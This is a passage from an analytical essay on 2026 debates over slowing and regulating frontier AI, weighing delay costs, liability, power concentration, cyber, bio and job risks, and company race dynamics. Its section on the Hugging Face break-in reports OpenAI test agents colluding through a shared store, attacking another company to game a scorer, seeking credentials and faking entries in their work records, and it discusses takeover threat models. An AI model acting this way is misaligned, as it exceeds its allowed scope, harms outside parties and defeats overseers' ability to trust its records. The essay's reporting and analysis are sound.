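The table assumes that B is $1 trillion a year. It gives the break-even point for three sizes of disaster, and the expected saving if the year lowers the probability of disaster by 1 or 0.1 percentage points.

| Loss from the disaster (L) | Reduction needed to justify the delay | Expected saving from a 1-point reduction | Expected saving from a 0.1-point reduction |
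|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 10 points | $0.1 trillion | $0.01 trillion |
| $100 trillion | 1 point | $1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.1 point | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |

The delay costs $1 trillion in every row. If the worst plausible outcome is a $10 trillion disaster, reducing its probability by even a full percentage point is worth only a tenth of the cost of the delay, which supports Andreessen's position. If the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, the same reduction is worth ten times the cost of the delay. Someone who thinks extinction is possible will set L even higher.

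The same calculation can be made in lives. If AI would save a million people a year, delaying it by a year would be justified if the delay cut the chance of an attack that killed a billion people, the figure Gates has used, by more than 0.1 percentage points. For an attack that killed 100 million, the delay would have to cut the chance by more than one percentage point.

Supporters of delay have to show that the extra time would make people safer, not just that the disaster would be terrible, because a large enough L makes almost any delay look worthwhile. If companies spent a year storing up computing power and then raced ahead, the risk might not fall at all, and then no value of L could justify the delay. The risk could even rise if a less careful foreign developer took the lead, as Zuckerberg fears. Each further year also needs its own justification, because the first may fix the easiest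 problems and the tenth may add little. This makes Lifland's long slowdown harder to justify than the year or two Amodei wants.

Amodei said at the Salesforce conference that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value. If he is right, much of the benefit could keep growing during a delay, as businesses and hospitals learned to use the models they already had. B should then include only what newer models would have added in that year. If this came to $200 billion instead of $1 trillion, the delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1. But cures for major diseases may depend on stronger models, and those patients could lose nearly the whole benefit by waiting.

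Some of the measures that Gates and Amodei propose would delay very little, so the argument against delay barely applies to them. Reporting an incident to a regulator takes staff time but need not delay a model. The argument is stronger against a block on training or a long waiting period.

### Punishing harmful uses instead of restricting models

Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay that the law already covers most of the bad things people might do with AI. It is a crime to break into a government computer, rob a bank or make a biological weapon, whatever tool the criminal uses. On this view, the police should use AI to help them prevent those crimes and prosecute the ones they cannot prevent. A law against an AI model would also burden the many people who use it for something else.

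LeCun reaches a similar conclusion as a researcher. When California was considering a bill on frontier models in 2024, he wrote that regulators should control applications, not technology, and that holding developers liable for other people's misuse would stop technology development altogether. Christina Montgomery's 2023 proposal to the Senate went further than prosecuting crimes because it would have set requirements for risky uses before anyone was harmed.

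Rules on how AI is used have some advantages. The same model may help one customer design a vaccine and another design a poison, and its developer often can't tell which is which. Using AI to read hospital scans raises different questions from using it to refuse bank loans, and the agencies that supervise hospitals and banks already understand those businesses. Rules on uses also don't require anyone to guess how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

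Punishment works best when the police can find an offender who fears it, and when society can survive the first offence. Both are true of most fraud, but much less true of someone who wants to start a pandemic, who may expect to die and could kill millions before a trial. Zuckerberg has a better answer for this case, which is for governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous physical materials. He reasons that materials are easier to control than knowledge. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs supplies and equipment. This would be an external control, although it would fall mainly on laboratories and their suppliers rather than AI companies.

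He is less persuasive about what to do if it fails. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Waiting for examples won't help if the first is an engineered pandemic. The past record is also weak evidence if it partly reflects how few people had the skill.

Accidents like the one in July raise another difficulty because there is no criminal to punish. A legislature could keep the principle by counting a developer's own tests as a use. Giving thousands of agents access to the internet is a use of a model, and the law could set conditions for it as it does for a hospital. Such rules would cover much of what Amodei wants from rules on internal use without licensing the model itself. They would not cover a model that was dangerous to train or store, for example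 because a thief could copy it.

### Customers, insurers and courts

Zuckerberg argued in a post on 15 September that the market already rewards safety. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, so companies have a strong incentive to build models that do what people ask. He added that every laboratory should move at whatever pace it needs to train its models safely, and that laboratories face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta, for example, had held back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security.

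Customers care mostly about what an agent does to them. If it deletes their files or leaks their messages, they will leave, and the company will probably fix the fault faster than a regulator could write a rule. But an agent can also harm people who are not its customers. Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that attacked it, and a fraudster may be happy with an agent that helps him commit fraud. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries" on what an agent will do for its user, but the demand for obedient agents gives companies little reason to enforce them. Customers also cannot discipline a company over a model that it has not yet sold and is using only to build the next one.

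In his August essay he concluded more broadly that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals. Popularity is weak evidence of that, because users can see whether an agent booked the right flight but not whether it would behave well if it had far more power or believed that nobody was watching. Hinton and Christiano's warning about training on people's ratings also applies here.

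Sacks relies more on the courts. He objected to an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes companies pay when a defective product injures someone, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks wants liability to replace regulation, while LeCun thinks that liability for other people's misuse would stop development. The two could agree that a developer should pay for defects in its product but not for its customers' crimes. But if a model with weak safeguards helped a criminal, a court would have to decide whether to treat the harm as the result of a defect or of a customer's crime.

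Liability has a good record with ordinary products, because it gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no legislator thought of. It works far less well when a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the victims could recover at most $1 trillion, so the company's expected liability is no more than $10 billion. The public would benefit greatly from a $20 billion safeguard that removed the danger, but the shareholders could expect to lose money by paying for it.

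Insurers can supply some of the missing pressure for safety. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents may inspect a company's safeguards, charge more for careless work or refuse to cover it, much as an outside evaluator would. But the insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit, and no private insurer can promise to pay for a global catastrophe. A company can also go without insurance unless the law requires it, in which case the pressure comes partly from government.

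Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove the maker was careless. She presents this as Europe choosing liability over an approval process. The change is a step towards what Sacks recommends, but the EU's AI Act also places duties on AI developers before anyone sues. European lawmakers therefore combine liability with rules set in advance, as Amodei would.

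### Zuckerberg's case for spreading the power

Zuckerberg makes the most original argument on this side, which is for a balance of power. He thinks researchers cannot perfect one benevolent superintelligence that serves everyone, because people disagree about what is good. He would give everyone a superintelligent agent and let the agents check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy. He thinks the danger is a superintelligence that only a few people, or only the AI itself, can direct. He considers it especially dangerous for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, even in the name of safety.

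He says, for example, that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He expects widely available AI to improve computer security in the same way, by helping people find and repair weaknesses in every system. He notes that Hugging Face relied on open models when patching vulnerabilities after its security incident.

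The comparison works where defence keeps up with attack. Even the courtroom example includes an outside authority, because both lawyers face a judge and must follow the same rules. In computer security, a defender has to fix each weakness on every system, while an attacker needs only one out-of-date system. Zuckerberg may be right that defenders will win in the long run, when AI can prove most of the world's code secure, but hospitals and water companies have to withstand attacks until then. Defence is harder still in biology, where a billion people with superintelligent biologists could not stop one person from releasing a virus, though they might develop a vaccine sooner.

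Zuckerberg, to his credit, raises the harder case of recursive self-improvement himself. He writes that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals, and only the rest to self-improvement.

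Zuckerberg's own figure shows how little that remedy guarantees. Suppose companies reserve 90 percent of the world's computing power for people and give 10 percent to a self-improving system. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient and no one else improves, it has the equivalent of 1,000 units of intelligence to people's 90. At that efficiency, it would need only about 1 percent of the world's computing power to match all the rest. People would regain their majority if the improvement spread to their agents too, and Zuckerberg says that AI companies copy innovations within months. The balance therefore depends much less on the share of computers than on how fast improvements spread and what the system does in the meantime.

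Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked what made Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He wanted governments to help bring about a pause. Zuckerberg's essay also came at a bad time. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

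Others doubted that Meta's plan would spread power. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power". If Meta provides the agent, Meta can also change what it does, what it costs and who may use it. Open-weight models address much of this objection, because people can run private copies. Zuckerberg supports open models and says Meta will soon resume releasing some of them. Until it does, its users will depend on the company, and they may still depend on it for its best models afterwards.

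Zuckerberg's warning about concentration also applies less to some controls than to others. A regulator that tested AI models would not possess a superintelligence, just as a bank inspector does not own the bank's money. Embedded evaluators could make concentration less likely by revealing what a laboratory was keeping for itself, which is the situation he fears most. His argument does count against Gates's proposed ban on removable safeguards, which would leave the public dependent on a few companies for the strongest AI. Gates himself worried about such concentration in 2016.

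### The replies to Amodei

When Amodei asked companies in September to control the pace of frontier AI development, Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and that they should stop pretending the government had to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel". Zuckerberg did not name Amodei, but wrote of Meta's decision to delay Muse, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

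Both have a point. A company that thinks its next model is too dangerous to train can stop without permission from Congress, and Anthropic has shown with its 14-day rule that it can hold back on its own, at least slightly. It is fair to ask chief executives who call for limits while building as fast as any rival why they don't slow down on their own.

The reply does not solve Amodei's problem. A company that slows down alone still loses ground to its rivals, and Sacks recommends a joint agreement but refuses the waiver that would make it clearly legal. A law binding every frontier company would avoid both difficulties. Sacks rejected an approval regime in September, but his October remark about "true frontier companies" suggests he might accept something narrower.

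Muse is also a less demanding test than Zuckerberg implies. A company that delays a consumer product for a few months may lose some sales, but one that delays the research behind its next generation of models could fall behind its competitors. He described that pressure in August, when he wrote that a laboratory which does not let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself "will inherently fall behind". He also thought that even a two-month lead was incredibly valuable, and that delaying American releases by a month could put that lead at risk.

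In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the same race but trusts neither side to end it. He writes that regulation shapes what markets reward, and that an unrestrained contest for customers and investment is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He also objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

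## How serious and how near is the danger?

The case for slowing down depends on how bad a disaster would be and whether extra time would make it less likely. The leaders often fail to address each other's arguments on both points because they have different disasters in mind. Amodei is concerned mainly with disobedient AI agents, while Gates is concerned mainly with terrorists and criminals. The events of 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about disobedient agents and cyberattacks, but much less about biological weapons and jobs.

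### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the July break-in, over which California later sued OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove confidential details from their account.

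OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but some that were looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used it this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

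Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, chiefly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had concluded from the test's published paper that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. The investigators examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code. But OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have got perfect marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

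Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because it would have meant manipulating a real person. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of bounds, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined it. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

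The cooperation is the most troubling part. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked, and one agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the investigators examined, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computer systems. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom had long argued that a machine with almost any goal would find access and resources useful, and these agents sought access even though their goal was only to pass a test.

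The agents also tampered with the records of their own work. About 7 percent of the records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes were small trials, and the agents wrote almost entirely about fooling the scorer rather than people. But incident investigators read the same records, and the embedded evaluators Amodei wants would depend on them too.

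### What the break-in says about later systems

A sceptic can find ordinary causes for all this. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, did not fully isolate them from one another and, because it was testing hacking, switched off the filters that normally block such work. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that the company did not intend to release. An engineer could fix each of these mistakes without a law on frontier models. None of the evidence suggests that the agents were hostile to people or wanted power for its own sake.

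That is a fair reading of the causes, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the other 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI had also tried to fix the problem after an earlier intrusion into the same software store, by replacing the store on 6 July and wiping the messages that agents had left there. It restarted its experiments the next day, and within about 24 hours new agents had built another message board, so the fix had removed the opportunity only briefly and had not changed the agents' tendency to look for one.

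Nobody outside OpenAI has established what caused the tendency. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to study how training produced it, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check that a developer's fix addresses the cause, which could take weeks or months. Without that work, it is hard to predict whether the next generation of models will behave the same way.

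The investigation was also limited because the records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The count makes it hard to treat the July event as a one-off. It does not give a rate, though, and 19 cases would be far more alarming in a thousand runs than in a hundred million. The count can also rise because a company looks harder. To learn whether newer models behave better, a researcher would have to give several generations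 the same test and be sure that none of them detected that it was a test.

The events in July only partly support the most frightening forecasts. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, and Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The events in July showed that large numbers of agents can work together against their instructions, which many people would have called science fiction in 2023, but not that agents can survive an attempt to stop them. Most of those on the message board vanished at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. To take over, agents would have to be able to prevent both, and they would probably have to hide from people as well as from a scorer.

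So the incident is only moderate support for Christiano's three years, but it is enough to justify rules on how companies test powerful agents.

### Criminals with AI tools

Gates expects serious cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years, while Zuckerberg expects AI to eventually strengthen defenders more than attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, has supplied evidence that each could cite.

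On 24 November the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software with AI agents that security professionals use to test their clients' defences. They ran it on cheap open models or on models they reached through access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

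The agency found that the weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new, and it judged that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might be quieter. Andreessen could fairly conclude that organisations should fix their systems, that the police should pursue the criminals, and that there is no need to restrict a model.

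An attack that the victim could have prevented still does harm, and organisations have neglected basic security for decades. AI makes that neglect more harmful. Suppose one network in a hundred has a forgotten password key that lets an intruder in. A criminal who can examine 50 networks a year will find a victim about every two years. With AI agents that examine 5,000 a year, the same criminal will find 50 victims a year without learning anything new. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

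A week after its November findings, the agency published a more serious assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test yet built by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models. The test had no deliberately planted flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

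These findings are compatible because they describe different models. The November attackers mostly had cheap tools, whereas the December result shows what the best models can do. If open models catch up with that result, as they have with earlier ones, the comforting finding about ordinary precautions may not last. Martin reported that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, already expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automatic defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. That forecast covers only the short term, so Zuckerberg could still be right eventually.

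The agency also warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that AI-powered attacks would reach Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

Many of the attackers already use open models, which complicates the choice of controls. A rule that made Anthropic or OpenAI test its next model would not affect these attackers. Gates's ban on removable safeguards would keep stronger models out of their hands, at least if other countries adopted it, but it could not recall the models they have now. Better basic security would help against attacks with either current or stronger models.

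### Biological weapons

Gates worries most about a biological attack, which is also the danger with the weakest public evidence. His opponents do not deny that such an attack would be terrible, but they disagree with him about how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do.

Written tests suggest that AI could help an attacker a lot. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, tested AI models and expert virologists on difficult practical questions about laboratory work. The experts, who had internet access and answered questions chosen to suit their specialities, got about 22 percent right. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, got about 44 percent. With such a model, an attacker whose experiment failed would have something like a specialist to consult as often as needed.

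A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work, rather than just know the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus in a laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group (four people) and 7 percent of the internet group (five people) completed the core series. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

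This result is good news, and the best direct evidence against the view that a chatbot can turn anybody into a bioterrorist. It also supports Zuckerberg's belief that physical obstacles matter. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested beginners, and a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might gain much more from a model than a novice who cannot yet keep cells alive.

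A bigger problem is that both studies used models from 2025, which the leading companies have long since surpassed. We can't tell whether a null result from then still holds. A law requiring companies to repeat such trials with each frontier model and share the results would cost little compared with the harm at stake. Gates's demand for shared evaluations is easiest to defend here, because waiting for evidence from real attacks would be much worse.

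### Jobs

Gates's forecast on jobs is harder to reconcile with current figures. In his August essay, he warned that millions of jobs were at risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI and the future of humanity* (2026). In January, he had expected the effect on the job market to grow over the next five years, but acknowledged that the change might take longer, as Pringle (2026) reported in Fortune.

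Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards and far below the 25 percent of 1933 that Gates recalled.

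The layoff count can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. A company that overhired may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, since investors like to hear that it is becoming more efficient. Another may leave posts empty when people retire, which adds nothing to the count. Gates noted that the losses so far fall on young workers in occupations exposed to AI, as one would expect if companies were hiring fewer people instead of dismissing those they had.

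Even an accurate count of layoffs caused by AI would not be enough to predict future ones, because very different outcomes can follow the same small number. Suppose AI causes 60,000 layoffs next year, roughly the annual average so far.

| Change in the annual number of layoffs | Layoffs in the fifth year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Doubles each year | 960,000 | 1.9 million |
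| Triples each year | 4.9 million | 7.3 million |

Nobody could tell these apart by the first-year total. But the table also gives Gates's supporters reason for caution. Even if layoffs tripled every year, the five-year total would be around 4 percent of the American workforce, and many of those laid off would find other work. A slump like that of the 1930s would require layoffs to grow much faster, or hiring to fall sharply as well.

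There is also reason to expect employment to hold up for a while and then fall suddenly. If a job consists of ten equal tasks and AI can do five of them, each worker can serve twice as many customers. If lower prices then double demand, the employer still needs everybody. When AI can do nine tasks, demand has to rise tenfold for the employer to keep the same staff. Once AI can do all ten, the employer needs none of them, however strong demand is. Unemployment figures can therefore show little effect from growing AI ability until quite late.

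The 4.0 percent unemployment rate cannot refute Gates's forecast, so Congress should be wary of treating it as reassurance. But the rate doesn't support his forecast either, and people also predicted mass joblessness from earlier machines. Better tracking of job losses, one of the cheaper items on Gates's list, would be useful whether or not unemployment rises.

### When very capable AI might arrive

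The danger depends largely on how fast AI improves, and people close to the technology expect faster progress than others do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. They found that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the public. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their present work by then, while only 5 percent of US workers thought so about their own.

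The staff might be exaggerating, since they own or hope to own shares in a company that profits from high expectations, and people who doubt AI seldom apply to work there. But their daily experience also differs. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 percent said that it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. So the gap seems to come mainly from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do, and much less from different theories of the economy.

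When the researchers put each group's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for the staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. Even the lower figure would be extraordinary for an economy that usually grows at 2 or 3 percent.

A different panel gave much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

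The two surveys conflict less than the dates suggest. An AI could make one great discovery long before it could match a strong lawyer, teacher and accountant, and the panel's question requires all of them at once. The panel also answered before the summer, when Amodei says progress sped up sharply. Some real disagreement remains, because someone who expects AI to do 80 percent of an AI researcher's job by 2030 would be surprised if the rest of the professions took another 17 years.

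The timing matters for law because new institutions take years to build. If Congress created a regulator in 2027 and it needed four years to become competent, it would be ready in 2031. That is late if Anthropic's staff are right and comfortably early if the panel is. A regulator that is ready early wastes some money and may annoy companies needlessly, but one that is ready late might be useless. This favours starting soon, at least with light duties.

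But neither milestone measures danger. In 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face and criminals automated their hacking, though AI could not yet replace every profession. A government that waited for the panel's milestone before acting would have been too late for both.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will change a great deal but think people on both sides of the dispute are focusing on the wrong thing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress. Kapoor and Narayanan had set out a version of this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They did not use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they applied it even to electricity and the internet.

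Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. If AI generates a hundred promising compounds and hospitals can test only five, the rest go untested. Many sceptics stop at that objection, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to know whether society could make trials faster without making them less safe. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to study such bottlenecks.

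Kapoor and colleagues criticise AI's keenest promoters and some of its fiercest critics for the same mistake. They think both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, which leaves only how fast to build it open to argument. They would spread the effort over many defences and put more of it into resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes an aim in itself.

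This is a strong argument about jobs, and the best reason to think the turbulence Gates predicts will come more slowly than he expects. A bank that wanted to replace its accountants would first have to connect the model to old software, satisfy its auditors and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Gates would answer that AI spreads through computers and phones people already have, and that anyone can use it in ordinary language without special training. Criminal Law Library Blog's *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era* cites both points from his essay as differences from earlier automation. They make it easy to start using AI, but do much less to speed up the reorganisation of a bank.

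The argument is weaker for the other dangers. Criminals don't have to satisfy auditors, and in Britain they caused a noticeable rise in attacks within weeks. The July agents did their damage from inside OpenAI's own testing, so the harm didn't depend on society adopting them. Institutions slow down the people who work through them, so harmful uses may arrive before many beneficial ones.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to improving itself without people. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work, where success is a matter of judgement. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. These doubts are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, because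 an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's speed even if it is bad at choosing research questions. Full recursive self-improvement would also require AI to choose questions well, or to work so fast that the choice hardly mattered.

Their preferred remedy fits the British evidence on cyberattacks well, because ordinary security is a form of resilience and works no matter which model an attacker uses. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and if they are right, a plan that depends on keeping models away from dangerous people will eventually fail. Resilience has limits, though, because it can't undo deaths from a pandemic the way a backup can restore a company's files.

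### What would change each side's mind

A few observations over the next year or two ought to move people who are open to being moved.

| Danger | What should worry the sceptics | What should reassure the people who are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Disobedient agents | Agents keep running after their developer tries to stop them, or hide their actions from human investigators | Disobedience becomes rarer with each generation, on tests that the models do not recognise |
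| Cyberattacks | Attackers regularly break into organisations with good basic security | Damage falls while the number of attempts goes on rising |
| Biological weapons | Novices or trained biologists succeed at laboratory work far more often with current models | Larger trials with much stronger models still find little or no benefit |
| Jobs | Experienced workers in exposed occupations lose their jobs while the economy grows | Companies use AI heavily for several years and employment in those occupations holds up |

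Some people will resist any test result they dislike. A supporter of a halt can reply that well-behaved models are only pretending. That worry is reasonable today, but if no result could ever rule it out, it no longer depends on evidence. Zuckerberg, who would adjust once harmful examples appear, could treat bad laboratory results as early examples.

Kapoor and colleagues are unusually willing to test their own view, and plan to repeat their research trial regularly as models improve. If expert reviewers begin to accept papers from the trial, they will lose one of their main reasons for doubting a sudden acceleration, and Amodei's waiting period will look much more urgent.

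## Can companies restrain themselves?

People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether it needs a law, because they may differ on whether companies will take enough care on their own. Amodei believes one company's good example can lead others to act more safely, though he also wants legislation. Gates expects competition to make that harder. An example with two companies shows what each man has to assume, and the pledges and pauses of 2026 give some idea of whose view is more accurate.

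### Why both companies race

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to be careful or to race. Being careful means finishing their safety work before they build the next model. If both are careful, each gains 3, in whatever units it measures success. If both race, each gains 2, since they run more risk and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and gains 4, while the careful company gains 1.

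If a company expects its rival to be careful, it can get a payoff of 3 by being careful too, or 4 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it can get 1 by being careful or 2 by racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by both being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can end up in one without being reckless or dishonest.

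Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 1.5 on any company that races. A company that races alone gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both were careful. If its rival also races, it gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get by being careful. A company gains only 1 by racing, so any fine above 1 makes care the better choice in both cases. If both companies respond sensibly, neither pays the fine and each ends up with 3 instead of 2. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want a rule that binds his own company.

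| What the company does | Gain if its rival is careful | Gain if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 3 | 1 |
| Races | 4 | 2 |
| Races and pays a penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Races, when racing alone pays only 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The penalty also has to be likely. A fine of 3 sounds ample, but if the regulator catches one offender in four, racing costs only 0.75 on average and both companies will still race. If the regulator catches half of them, the average cost is 1.5 and they will stop. (A foreign competitor may be beyond the reach of any fine, which is a separate problem.)

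### What a "race to the top" has to assume

Amodei hopes companies will show some restraint without the threat of a fine. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces spread it to the rest of the industry. His main example is hiring. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

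If this pressure costs a company recruits and customers in the two-company example, its gain from racing alone might fall from 4 to 2.5. A company with a careful rival would then do better by being careful, so both would stay careful even without a penalty for racing. But the pressure has no effect when both companies race, because a safety-minded engineer has no better employer to go to. Each company still gets 2 by racing and would get only 1 by being careful, so both keep racing.

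Which of the two happens depends on trust. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care yields an average of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Racing yields 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Care is the better choice only when p is above two-thirds. A company could raise its rival's confidence by publicly taking care first. The rival would then follow, because following yields 3 and racing yields 2.5. With the original numbers, the rival would have raced, because racing yielded 4.

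Amodei therefore has to assume that a company that races alone loses more in staff, customers and reputation than it gains in speed, and that companies can see enough of one another's conduct to trust it. Gates denies the first assumption when he warns that competition will make cooperation harder. He also has an objection that would hold whatever the numbers were, because they include only what companies gain. Two companies could be content with 3 each while exposing everyone else to a risk that voters would refuse.

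The evidence for the hiring effect comes mostly from Amodei, but the effect is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice and are easy to see, such as publishing a test report. It is less plausible for a long delay, which is a much larger sacrifice and harder for a recruit to verify. Amodei concedes that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that needs its lead to influence others therefore cannot be careful for so long that it loses that lead.

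### What six companies promised the president

The White House Accord is the broadest test so far of whether companies will accept restraint without a law. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of five companies (Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai) and with Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. Despite its title, the Accord sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

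The text of the Accord, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

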